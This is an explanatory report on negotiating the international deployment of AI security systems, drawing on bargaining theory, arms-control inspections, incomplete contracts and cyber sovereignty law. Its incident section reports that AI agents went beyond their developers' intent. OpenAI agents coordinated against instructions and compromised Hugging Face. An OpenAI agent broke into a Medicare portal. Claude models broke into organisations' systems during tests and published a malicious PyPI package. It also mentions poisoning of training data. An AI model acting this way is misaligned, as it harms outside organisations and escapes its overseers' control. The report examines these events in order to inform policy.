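# Negotiating the International Deployment of AI Security Systems

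## AI security systems that cross borders, and who bargains over them

An AI security system uses artificial intelligence to find, report or block threats to computer networks, data centres or other AI systems. The threats may come from human attackers or from AI systems that go beyond their instructions. Most AI security systems serve the owner of the network they monitor. When a system built in one country is to be used in or for another, the receiving government must decide how much it may access and do, and the government of the country where it was built must decide whether to allow its export. No treaty deals specifically with such systems. Governments and companies settle these questions case by case, through export rules, contracts and talks.

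The systems under discussion fall into four kinds, some much closer to practical use than others. In the simplest, which is already in use, a developer gives a foreign government access to a model so that it can look for flaws in its own software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, thought Claude Mythos Preview too risky for public release. By early June 2026, it had extended access to the model to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries through Project Glasswing. The Australian government was among them, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a press item on the Australian MP's website.

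A monitor stationed in a host country's networks watches them continuously. Companies run AI monitors on their own systems, and vendors have long supplied ordinary security software to networks in other countries. However, no well-documented case exists of a state hosting another country's advanced AI monitor inside its government networks under a standing agreement. A security mechanism built into exported chips would check, for example, where a chip is, but so far only early parts of such a mechanism exist.

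The last kind, a guardian system, would have standing authority to watch or act across borders and would enforce international rules on AI. No such system exists, and the binding worldwide rules it would enforce have only been proposed. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests a narrow core of binding rules covering loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. These rules would apply only to systems that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. A United Nations scientific panel would review the threshold. The paper does not specify who or what would enforce the rules.

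### The agent incidents of 2026

Much of the current interest in AI security systems comes from a series of incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In the main cases, the developers were training or testing their models and did not intend to attack anyone.

The largest incident struck Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, against OpenAI's intentions. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and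 about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and ran code on 41 of the workers that process the platform's datasets.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment and had people on OpenAI's premises for six days, but it had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of the material in over a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reported that no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions.

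Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, and this order of discovery matters as much as the attack's scale. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

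The Australian case was smaller but more instructive for relations between states, because it involved a company in one country and the government of another. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

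The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and that the company had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

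After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The test prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. It did not name the organisations or their countries, so these cases provide evidence about how easily intrusions by agents go undetected, but little about borders.

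### Find, report, block, act

The kind of system determines where it is located, but how much a host gives up depends more on what the system is allowed to do there. From least to most powerful, it may be allowed to find threats, report them, block them or act against them.

A system that only finds vulnerabilities leaves the host government in control of nearly everything. A government that uses Mythos Preview to search its own software can choose which code to examine, what to repair, and when. But it must give a foreign product access to that code, which is already a concession if the model runs on the developer's computers.

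When a system reports what it has found, someone outside the host's chain of command learns of it. The Medicare breach illustrates the risk, although no security system was involved. From 12 August at the latest until 10 September, OpenAI had on file a working way into a government server, and the government did not know it existed. A reporting system could routinely put a host in that position. The host therefore has to settle who hears of a flaw, in what order and how quickly, before the system reports anything.

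Security systems that block threats automatically act without a human decision. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. That is a fair argument for acting quickly, but PyPI was enforcing its own rules on its own registry. A foreign system with the same power over a state's networks could mistake a hospital's traffic for an attack and cut it off without any official of that state making the decision.

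A system that acts also makes changes, such as installing a patch, withdrawing a password or shutting down a machine, perhaps one that belongs to somebody else. The Medicare agent again illustrates the access involved. According to OpenAI's email, the agent could make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files and settings, and create a small test file. A guard that repaired the same portal from abroad would need much the same access. The two differ in whether the host has given permission, and in whether the host can be confident that the guard stays within it.

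### The parties, sovereignty and consent

At least three parties have a direct stake when an AI security system is deployed across borders: the home state, the developer and the host state. The home state's law binds the developer, and its government can forbid the system's export. The developer builds the system, updates it and usually runs it. The host state is where the system operates, whether in its territory or on its networks. The home state and the developer can make separate decisions about the system. In 2026 the United States government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, and Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI that other countries used. A host can therefore reach terms with a company and still lose the system through a decision the company did not make.

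Third states take no part in the bargain but may feel its effects. Claude's package on PyPI ended up on an unrelated security company's scanner, and a defensive system that acts on the open internet could reach uninvolved parties in the same way. A state that found a foreign defensive system in its networks might also mistake it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raises the same problem by asking how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way after agents had entered sensitive infrastructure.

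International bodies could write the rules, run a system themselves or check on someone else's. At present they mostly convene talks and advise. Stauffacher proposes negotiating his binding core in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and leaving shared testing methods to technical bodies and the national institutes that evaluate advanced AI.

Sovereignty here means a state's right to decide what happens in its territory without outside control. Debates about AI use the word more broadly. Stauffacher distinguishes between control over data centres and computing power, the ambition to train leading models at home, and the right to set national rules. The four kinds of system affect these differently. A stationed monitor affects control over infrastructure, while a guardian that enforces international rules affects the right to make national ones. A lent model affects neither very much,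 but it may leave a state dependent on a capability that it cannot build. Few governments seem to want complete self-sufficiency, which the Stanford memo describes as widely seen as unfeasible. The memo suggests that they want something closer to "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices that suit their national interests.

A state can consent to let an outsider in without giving up its right to exclude outsiders. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state's valid consent to another state's act means that the act does not wrong the consenting state, as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. Much therefore depends on how precisely the parties write down those limits. A company may invite a foreign monitor into its own network as a customer, but its contract does not count as the state's consent.

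### Why states might want such systems abroad

The case for spreading defensive AI widely predates the incidents. In *Racing through a minefield*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2022) discussed what a careful company or government should do with very powerful AI when moving too fast could cause a catastrophe and moving too slowly could let somebody less careful cause one. He called this the AI deployment problem and compared it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers. One of his answers is defensive deployment, in which careful developers hold a system back until it is unlikely to do serious harm, then deploy it with some urgency to help protect the world from the systems of less careful developers. Another is global monitoring to notice dangerous projects and stop them.

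The argument extends easily to other countries. If a careless developer in one country can harm people in all the others, a careful developer that defends only its own customers, or its own country, leaves most of the danger in place. But any developer that believes it is the careful one can use the same reasoning to justify hurrying. Karnofsky, the idea's best-known advocate, also now works at Anthropic, as Robert Wiblin mentions in introducing an interview with him, and Anthropic supplies such systems. That does not make the argument wrong. The essay is about preventing catastrophe, though, and a host state will have other concerns to weigh.

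The events of 2026 support this argument fairly well on detection. Services Australia did not notice its intruder, nor did the two organisations that Anthropic reached. Developers held the evidence, in the Australian case on the other side of the Pacific. A government in that position has good reason to want better monitoring of its networks, even if it comes from abroad.

The evidence is more mixed on whether a country needs a foreign AI security system to stop such attacks. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company had begun forensic work with its own open-source models before OpenAI got in touch, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access programme only afterwards. Kwon described the breach at Services Australia as "not super-sophisticated", and Anthropic's models got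 in through weaknesses such as poor passwords. Ordinary security work would probably have prevented some of these intrusions.

The companies that develop AI agents could also guard against breaches at the source. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its test models did, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. These are the companies' own judgements, made after the event. If the companies are right, a country in Australia's position might gain more from rules on how foreign developers contain and monitor their agents, and how soon they must report a breach, than from a monitor within its own borders. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

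Some governments may not see rogue agents as the main danger. The Stanford memo, which draws on research and a workshop held on 17 June 2026, reports that debate in many middle powers and emerging economies has centred on dependence, market concentration and subordination to larger powers, while cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents have seemed remote. The workshop took place before the July disclosures, and the memo acknowledges that serious cross-border harm could change priorities. It also raises the possibility that the United States could offer assured access to its most advanced AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security, but expresses doubt that many countries currently trust American assurances enough to rely on them.

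## When a deal is possible

A government can accept a foreign AI security system it distrusts. Distrust lowers the value of the offer, but a deal is still possible if some set of terms leaves every party better off than having no agreement. A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. For a host, that might be a security system of its own. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every party prefers to its outside option. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes a bargaining problem as one in which several deals fall within this range and the parties disagree about which is best. If no deal falls within the range, better diplomacy will not produce one until somebody changes the offer or the outside options.

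### A worked example

A host weighs the protection it would gain against the secrets it would expose and the risk of losing the service. It then subtracts the price and compares the result with its outside option. The figures in this example are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

A foreign system would save the host 6 in damage from attacks. It would also let its operators see into government networks, exposing secrets worth 3. Each year there is a 10% chance that the developer or the home state will cut off the service. By then the host would rely on the system and would lose 20 from a cut-off, an average loss of 2 a year. The foreign system is therefore worth 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 to the host before it pays anything. A home-built system would save only 3 and cost 1, for a net value of 2, so the host would refuse the foreign system even if it were free.

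The provider then improves its offer. It filters the logs before they leave the host's network, which cuts the exposure from 3 to 1.5. It also agrees to a notice period, which cuts the risk of a damaging cut-off from 10% to 5% and the average loss from 2 to 1. The foreign system is now worth 3.5 to the host, 1.5 more than the home-built one, so the host will pay up to 1.5.

| | Foreign system, first offer | Foreign system, revised offer | Home-built system |
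|---|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Secrets exposed | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average loss from a cut-off | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Cost of building and running it | – | – | −1 |
| Value to the host, before any price | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |

The provider spends 2 on the service and gains 1 from safer networks, because fewer attacks reach it through the host. It therefore needs a price of at least 1, and the bargaining range runs from 1 to 1.5.

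Neither improvement would have been enough alone. With filtered logs and no notice period, the foreign system would be worth 2.5, and the host would pay at most 0.5. With a notice period and unfiltered logs, it would be worth 2, the same as the home-built system, and the host would pay nothing. Negotiators who tried each concession separately, and dropped it when it didn't produce a deal, would wrongly conclude that no deal was possible.

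In general, a bargaining range exists when

V − E − pL − H ≥ C − G

Here V is the damage prevented, E the cost of exposure, p the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss if one happens, and H the value of the home-built system. C is the provider's cost and G its gain from the host's security. The left side is the most the host will pay, and the right side is the least the provider will accept. The left side is −1 under the first offer and 1.5 under the revised one, while the right side is 1 under both.

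Because the range is only 0.5 wide, small changes can eliminate it. It disappears if the risk of a cut-off rises above 7.5%, or if better open-source models make the home-built system worth more than 2.5. The records that a host most wants to hide may contain traces of an intruder, and the deal would fail if filtering them reduced the damage prevented from 6 to below 5.5.

The example also treats the provider as one party, but the costs and gains may fall on different parties. Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of 2, while its home state gets the gain of 1 from safer networks. The developer would ask for at least 2, and the host would refuse. The home state would have to contribute at least 0.5 for a deal to be possible. A government that wants its companies to protect other countries may therefore have to pay for some of that protection.

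Real negotiators would not have such figures. Exposed secrets have no market price, and Washington's decision to block Fable is too little evidence to estimate how often a home state will cut off a service. The parties also have reasons to mislead each other. Fearon points out that negotiators are usually unsure of the worst terms the other side would accept, which leaves room for bluffing. If the host in the example insisted it could pay no more than 1.2, and the provider insisted it needed 1.3, the talks could collapse even though both would have gained from a deal.

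### How much a host can reveal

The exposure problem is hardest between states that may one day fight each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why such rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. States spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that arming would produce and save the expense. Fear of secret cheating does not seem enough to explain why they seldom do, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman therefore also ask why states refuse inspections.

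Coe and Vaynman answer that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Fearon recounts that when the American envoy Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use inspections to spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will always go for the cheese.

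In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Detection becomes more likely as the first state opens itself to more monitoring. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness meets two requirements. The transparency requirement is that detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

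In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value beyond whether each state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They can also avoid exposing military secrets to inspectors when spies or satellites can detect violations from outside, because then neither state has to let inspectors in.

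Historical cases support the argument. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, whose construction spies could watch, but failed to limit air and land forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

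The most useful precedent for people negotiating AI agreements comes from the Cold War, when a change in the method of inspection made a deal possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two countries agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The filtered logs in the worked example serve roughly the same purpose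 as the sensor.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the largest arms races in history, but the evidence doesn't establish how often it was decisive, because it comes from selected cases rather than every negotiation. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics more. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners at home have something to object to because neither side can safely accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

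The theory applies fully to a guardian system that enforced rules on AI, because a state it monitored might want to cheat. An ordinary monitor has an easier task, since a host that wants protection has little reason to hide an intruder. But the monitor still needs to read enough traffic to catch attackers, and government networks carry that traffic alongside state secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe where secrets sit close to what is being inspected. They also expect it to be severe where the inspected item is hard to tell from civilian equipment, which is why they judge cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states do not want to lose the civilian uses to arms control.

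The developer risks exposure too. A host will want to check that the system does only what the agreement allows, but the developer will not want to hand over its model or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. They outline technical methods that could limit the leak, but expect that states could get around the chip-based ones until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. This makes verification look more feasible, but physical access is the kind of openness that rivals have most often refused.

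Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a given level of access always reveals the same amount, which may not hold when an AI model is updated every month. The sensor at the missile plant nearly met that assumption because it kept doing the same narrow job. A new version of an AI model may infer more from the same logs than the old one could, so a filter that protected the host's secrets in January may fail in June even if nobody changes the filter or the contract. The host therefore has to negotiate a rule for accepting new versions as well as a level of access. If it needs three months to check each version and a new one arrives every month, it must either run software that is three months out of date, which reduces its protection, or trust software it has not checked, which increases its exposure.

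### Why lasting deals are harder to settle

Once a bargaining range exists, the parties still have to agree on one point within it. Fearon showed that the prospect of dealing with each other for a long time can delay this agreement, because a state that will have to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. Many earlier scholars had expected this prospect, which they called the shadow of the future, to make agreement easier, because a state that cheats can suffer for it later. Fearon agreed that it helps to enforce a deal.

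His model has two phases. In the first, each of two states holds out for the deal it prefers, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the chosen deal, and cooperation ends permanently if either is caught cheating. Suppose a state's preferred deal is worth x a year to it, the other deal is worth y, and it discounts future gains at a yearly rate r. If the deal lasts indefinitely, holding out successfully is worth (x − y)/r. In the worked example, x − y is 0.5 a year, so holding out successfully is worth 0.5 under a one-year contract. Under an indefinite contract, it is worth 5 at a discount rate of 10% and 10 at a rate of 5%.

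Fearon also derives how long the parties can be expected to hold out. When their shares of the benefits add up to 1, and having no agreement costs them c₁ and c₂ a year, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In his illustration, the winner takes the whole benefit, delay costs each side 5 a year and the discount rate is 10%. The average wait for agreement is then one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within the first year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait to two years and lowers that chance to 39%. The formula describes the outcomes in which the parties do not settle at once. In the model's other outcomes, one side may give way immediately.

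In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement has more power because it can wait longer. A host with a good home-built system has this advantage, and so does a developer with many other customers. When several countries are negotiating, a state that holds out too long may be left out of a deal the others make. Fearon expects this risk to make states more willing to settle, unless the agreement cannot work without them. A small host competing with its neighbours for early access to a model would have reason to settle quickly.

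The model is simplest when only two deals are available. A price is easier to compromise on, and parties who knew each other's bottom lines could settle in the middle at once. If they do not know each other's limits, either side may still hold out to show that it can wait. Two governments can split $0.5 billion, but it is less obvious how they would split a term such as the right to switch a system off.

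Trade and arms talks offer some support for Fearon's account. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, satellites had largely solved the problem of checking compliance, and the superpowers struggled instead over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fearon presents this evidence as preliminary. Discount rates are hard to measure, and complex issues or the need for domestic approval can also delay talks. He also notes that states seldom negotiate seriously when they expect cheating, so a study of actual negotiations will tend to underestimate how often the fear of cheating prevents serious talks.

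Fearon's argument implies that parties will bargain harder over terms that last longer. When software changes every month, a contract for one version soon loses its value, so neither side gains much by holding out. Rules about who controls updates or receives findings may outlast dozens of versions, so the parties should bargain hard over them. The events of 2026 fit this pattern, since Anthropic has already lent Mythos Preview abroad while a guardian system is still only a proposal. This is weak evidence, however, because lending a model also demands much less of a host, which alone could explain the difference.

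Frequent updates also make enforcement harder. In Fearon's model, a deal holds more easily when the parties can detect cheating quickly, because a delay lets the cheater profit before anyone responds. Within minutes, an update can change what a system collects, but the host may need months to notice. Even partners that expect to work together for decades may therefore doubt that the agreement will hold.

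### What the agreement leaves out

No negotiator can foresee what every update will do, so an agreement on an AI security system will have gaps. In *Contracting States*, Cooley and Spruyt treat such gaps as a normal and sometimes useful part of agreements between states. They borrow the term "incomplete contract" from economics and use it to mean an intentionally ambiguous agreement that the parties expect to renegotiate. They use the concept to explain how states divide and transfer sovereign territory and functions, and why some of these arrangements last while others collapse. Their cases include decolonisation, regional economic integration and American military bases overseas. *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* also notes that states can give outside partners domestic authority.

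Leaving some questions open lets the parties sign an agreement before they have settled everything and adjust as circumstances change. But someone must decide the questions the agreement does not answer, and the right to do so is called a residual right. Suppose an agreement allows a foreign monitor to read network logs and does not mention staff messages. If the host holds the residual rights, the monitor may not read the messages until the host agrees. If the developer holds them, the monitor may read the messages until the host negotiates a ban.

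Incomplete contracts also create a danger of hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other uses that dependence to demand better terms. A party that foresees this may invest too little or refuse to sign.

American bases in the Philippines illustrate both problems. A 1947 agreement let the United States use bases there for 99 years, and the Americans built large installations that they could not move, such as the Subic Bay naval base. In 1966 the two governments shortened the term to end in 1991. A 1979 amendment confirmed Philippine sovereignty over the bases and put a Filipino commander in charge of each, while the United States kept control of the facilities it used. It also required a review every five years, which gave Manila regular opportunities to ask for more. Washington promised aid averaging $100 million a year for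 five years in 1979, $180 million a year for five years in 1983 and $481 million a year for two years in 1988.

Inflation and the strategic value of the bases probably contributed to this rise along with hold-up. But the Americans had installations they could not move and an agreement about to expire, which put them in a poor position to refuse. Despite their investment, they lost their place after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty in 1991, and the last American forces left Subic Bay the following year.

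With an AI security system, the host would usually come to depend on the developer instead. The developer can supply the same software to another country, while the host reorganises its security work around the system and may let its own specialists go. Suppose that in the worked example this reduces the value of the home-built alternative from 2 to 0.5. The host would then pay up to 3 to keep the foreign system, so a developer that first accepted a price of 1.25 could ask for more than twice as much at renewal. The host could protect itself by keeping its own system in reserve, but the full cost of 1 a year would be twice the 0.5 that the deal creates. This would be worthwhile only if the reserve system also greatly reduced the damage from a cut-off.

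The home state can also create a hold-up. Once the host depends on the system, the home state could demand a concession on an unrelated matter in return for continuing to allow the export. A notice period would offer little protection against this if only the developer had agreed to it.

Residual rights are also harder to defend when software changes every month. A host government can see a foreign military building a new runway and object before it is finished, but an update may give a monitor new abilities before the host knows about them. The developer may then exercise residual rights that formally belong to the host, because it controls the updates. To make those rights effective, the host needs the power to delay or reject an update.

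Renegotiating the whole agreement every month would be impractical, so the parties need a default rule for changes the agreement does not mention. They could require the host to approve each new function before it operates. This protects the host's secrets, but an urgent repair might have to wait while officials examine it. If updates instead take effect unless the host objects, repairs arrive sooner and the developer gains more freedom. The parties could also allow immediate repairs to existing functions but require consent for any change that lets the system read new kinds of data. They would then have to agree on who classifies each update.

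Contract length poses a similar difficulty. Fearon's argument supports short contracts because the parties have less reason to haggle over them, but every renewal gives the stronger side another chance to exploit the other's dependence. A long contract that fixes the price and lets the host leave early would reduce that danger for the host, but it would also shift risk to the developer, which would want compensation. In the worked example, the host could pay at most 0.5 above the developer's minimum price before the home-built system became the better choice.

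## Why states resist ceding sovereignty

A host may refuse a foreign AI security system even when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Officials usually justify such a refusal by citing sovereignty, which covers five different objections. A government may fear dependence on a foreign supplier, espionage, the loss of its right to make rules, unequal treatment, or a transfer of power to people its voters cannot remove. A provision of the agreement that addresses one objection may do nothing for the others. For instance, requiring notice before a cut-off reduces dependence but not the risk of espionage, because the system still reads just as much traffic.

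Stauffacher's distinction between infrastructure, capability and regulatory sovereignty helps to show what each kind of system puts at stake.

| System | Control over infrastructure | Ability to build advanced AI | Right to set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent model | Slight, unless sensitive code goes abroad | May weaken the case for funding a domestic model | The developer's terms of use apply |
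| Stationed monitor | Foreign software works inside the host's networks | The host's own specialists may leave | The developer's idea of a threat may prevail |
| Mechanism in chips | Hardware reports to an outsider | Could limit what the host trains | Another state's export conditions follow the chips |
| Guardian system | An outsider can watch or act | Could stop some training altogether | International rules override national ones |

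Stauffacher considers infrastructure sovereignty the easiest kind to reconcile with international cooperation, because he is thinking of countries that build their own data centres, which need not cause problems for other countries. A stationed monitor is harder to reconcile with infrastructure sovereignty, because it works inside the infrastructure that the host wants to control.

### Dependence on a foreign supplier

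Stanford's memo found that middle powers fear dependence more than rogue AI. Washington's block on Fable reinforced their fear of dependence. Poorer countries also had more immediate worries about AI, such as the loss of informal jobs. Governments that distrusted American assurances saw little value in a promise of access unless they could retaliate if Washington broke it.

The memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data as leverage that some countries could use. But a threat to withhold them may work only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere, and some states have nothing comparable to withhold. The memo is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many officials accept them. National policies are consistent with those arguments. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites an index that, by January 2026, had counted nearly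 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI free from foreign control.

Dependence can also expose a country to other countries' wars. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A government that ran its network defences from such a centre could lose them when it most needed them.

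The best argument against refusing a foreign system is that refusal seldom ends a state's dependence on foreign technology. Calixto points out in *AI governance rules are being written without you* that Latam-GPT, a language model developed by Chile's national AI centre with contributions from 15 Latin American countries, will run on Amazon's cloud until a planned regional supercomputer is ready. A domestically built monitoring system might likewise need foreign chips or cloud services. The Stanford memo predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic or open-source models as a fallback. A simpler fallback model could keep basic monitoring going if foreign access were cut off, but it would help much less against attackers using the most advanced models.

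### Espionage and the law of cyberspace

A monitor with permission to read government traffic can access information that a foreign spy would have to break in to get. The host state may also be unable to find out what the developer's home state orders the developer to hand over. Chinese regulators voiced a similar suspicion in 2025, when they questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips.

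One reply is that capable states already spy on each other's networks, and a good monitor may stop some of this spying, so the host should compare the secrets it would expose to the monitor with those it is losing anyway. But that comparison can reassure the host only if it has some remedy when an outsider takes more than the host agreed to share.

International law offers a host only a limited remedy because states, while accepting that they are all sovereign, disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule in cyberspace. Some hold that a state breaks the law merely by entering another state's computers without permission. Others hold that it must also do something more, such as cause damage or coerce the other government.

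Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, attributes states' disagreement over when hacking violates sovereignty to what each stands to gain. A strict rule protects a state's networks but restricts its own hacking abroad. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state is unlawful, whatever its effects. Most Western states are closer to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts under the auspices of a NATO-accredited centre. These states accept sovereignty as a binding rule but look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions before calling an operation a violation.

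Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty exists yet for cyber operations, and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The United States has said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", without committing to such a rule. China and Russia invoke sovereignty but are frequently accused of violating it. Kurosaki argues that this doesn't weaken the rule, because they deny the intrusions rather than claiming a right to carry them out.

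If a foreign intelligence service secretly copies files from a ministry, France and the African Union consider the intrusion itself illegal. Under the Tallinn test it probably isn't, because the ministry's computers still work. The British approach makes it even harder to object, because nobody has forced the ministry to change a policy.

Kurosaki argues that AI is giving the more permissive states a reason to reconsider. A test that looks for visible damage may miss both the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the corruption of its training data. Copying the weights leaves the original model working normally. Corrupted training data can plant behaviour that stays hidden for months or years, and researchers showed that as little as $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets behind major models.

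The United States has treated the weights of advanced AI models as a national security asset. The Biden administration placed export controls on them, although the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. If another state stole the weights, the United States would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion unlawful under international law. It could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but it could not easily justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach.

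This is stronger evidence of a change in interests than of a change in law. A rule becomes customary law only when states follow it consistently and believe the law requires them to, and Kurosaki does not report that London or Washington has changed position. The United States has opposed creating a dedicated international law group within the UN's new cybersecurity forum. Kurosaki believes the law is moving towards the strict rule, but he does not urge Washington to adopt it.

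AI security systems further complicate each state's interests. Japan relies on the freedom that the Tallinn test leaves, because its active cyberdefence framework lets officials enter and neutralise systems abroad. A country that hosts a foreign monitor benefits from a strict rule, while one that wants its own security system to shut down a server overseas benefits from a looser one, and many governments may want both protection at home and freedom to act abroad.

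A host can avoid some of this uncertainty by listing in the agreement what the system may access. Any access beyond the list would then break the agreement, whatever customary law may require. But the host would need the home state's signature as well as the developer's, because international law generally attributes a private company's conduct to a state only if the state directed or controlled it, or gave the company governmental authority. A developer that exceeded the list on its own might therefore break its contract and the host's domestic law without its home state breaking any international rule.

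### Rules from elsewhere

Even a monitor that leaked nothing would apply its developer's definition of a threat, which might conflict with the host state's law. The developer might classify a tool for evading censorship as harmless when the host's law forbids it, or as malicious when the law allows it.

Calixto, an independent consultant on AI governance, calls the wider problem "algorithmic governance dependence". Countries that adopt American AI also adopt decisions already made about which suppliers to trust, what uses to permit and where data must flow, usually without having had a say in them. She points to the State Department's February 2026 instruction to American diplomats to oppose foreign "data sovereignty" initiatives.

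Recent health agreements show how a contract can set such rules. In late 2025, the United States signed agreements with seven African countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026). JURIST reports that the recipients must use specific technology systems to digitise health data and comply with random audits.

Calixto argues that governments should treat buying AI as a form of rule-making. They should open the contract terms to public scrutiny, negotiate regionally where they can, and insist on a right to audit. This is good advice for a large buyer, but a small country that needs protection quickly may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

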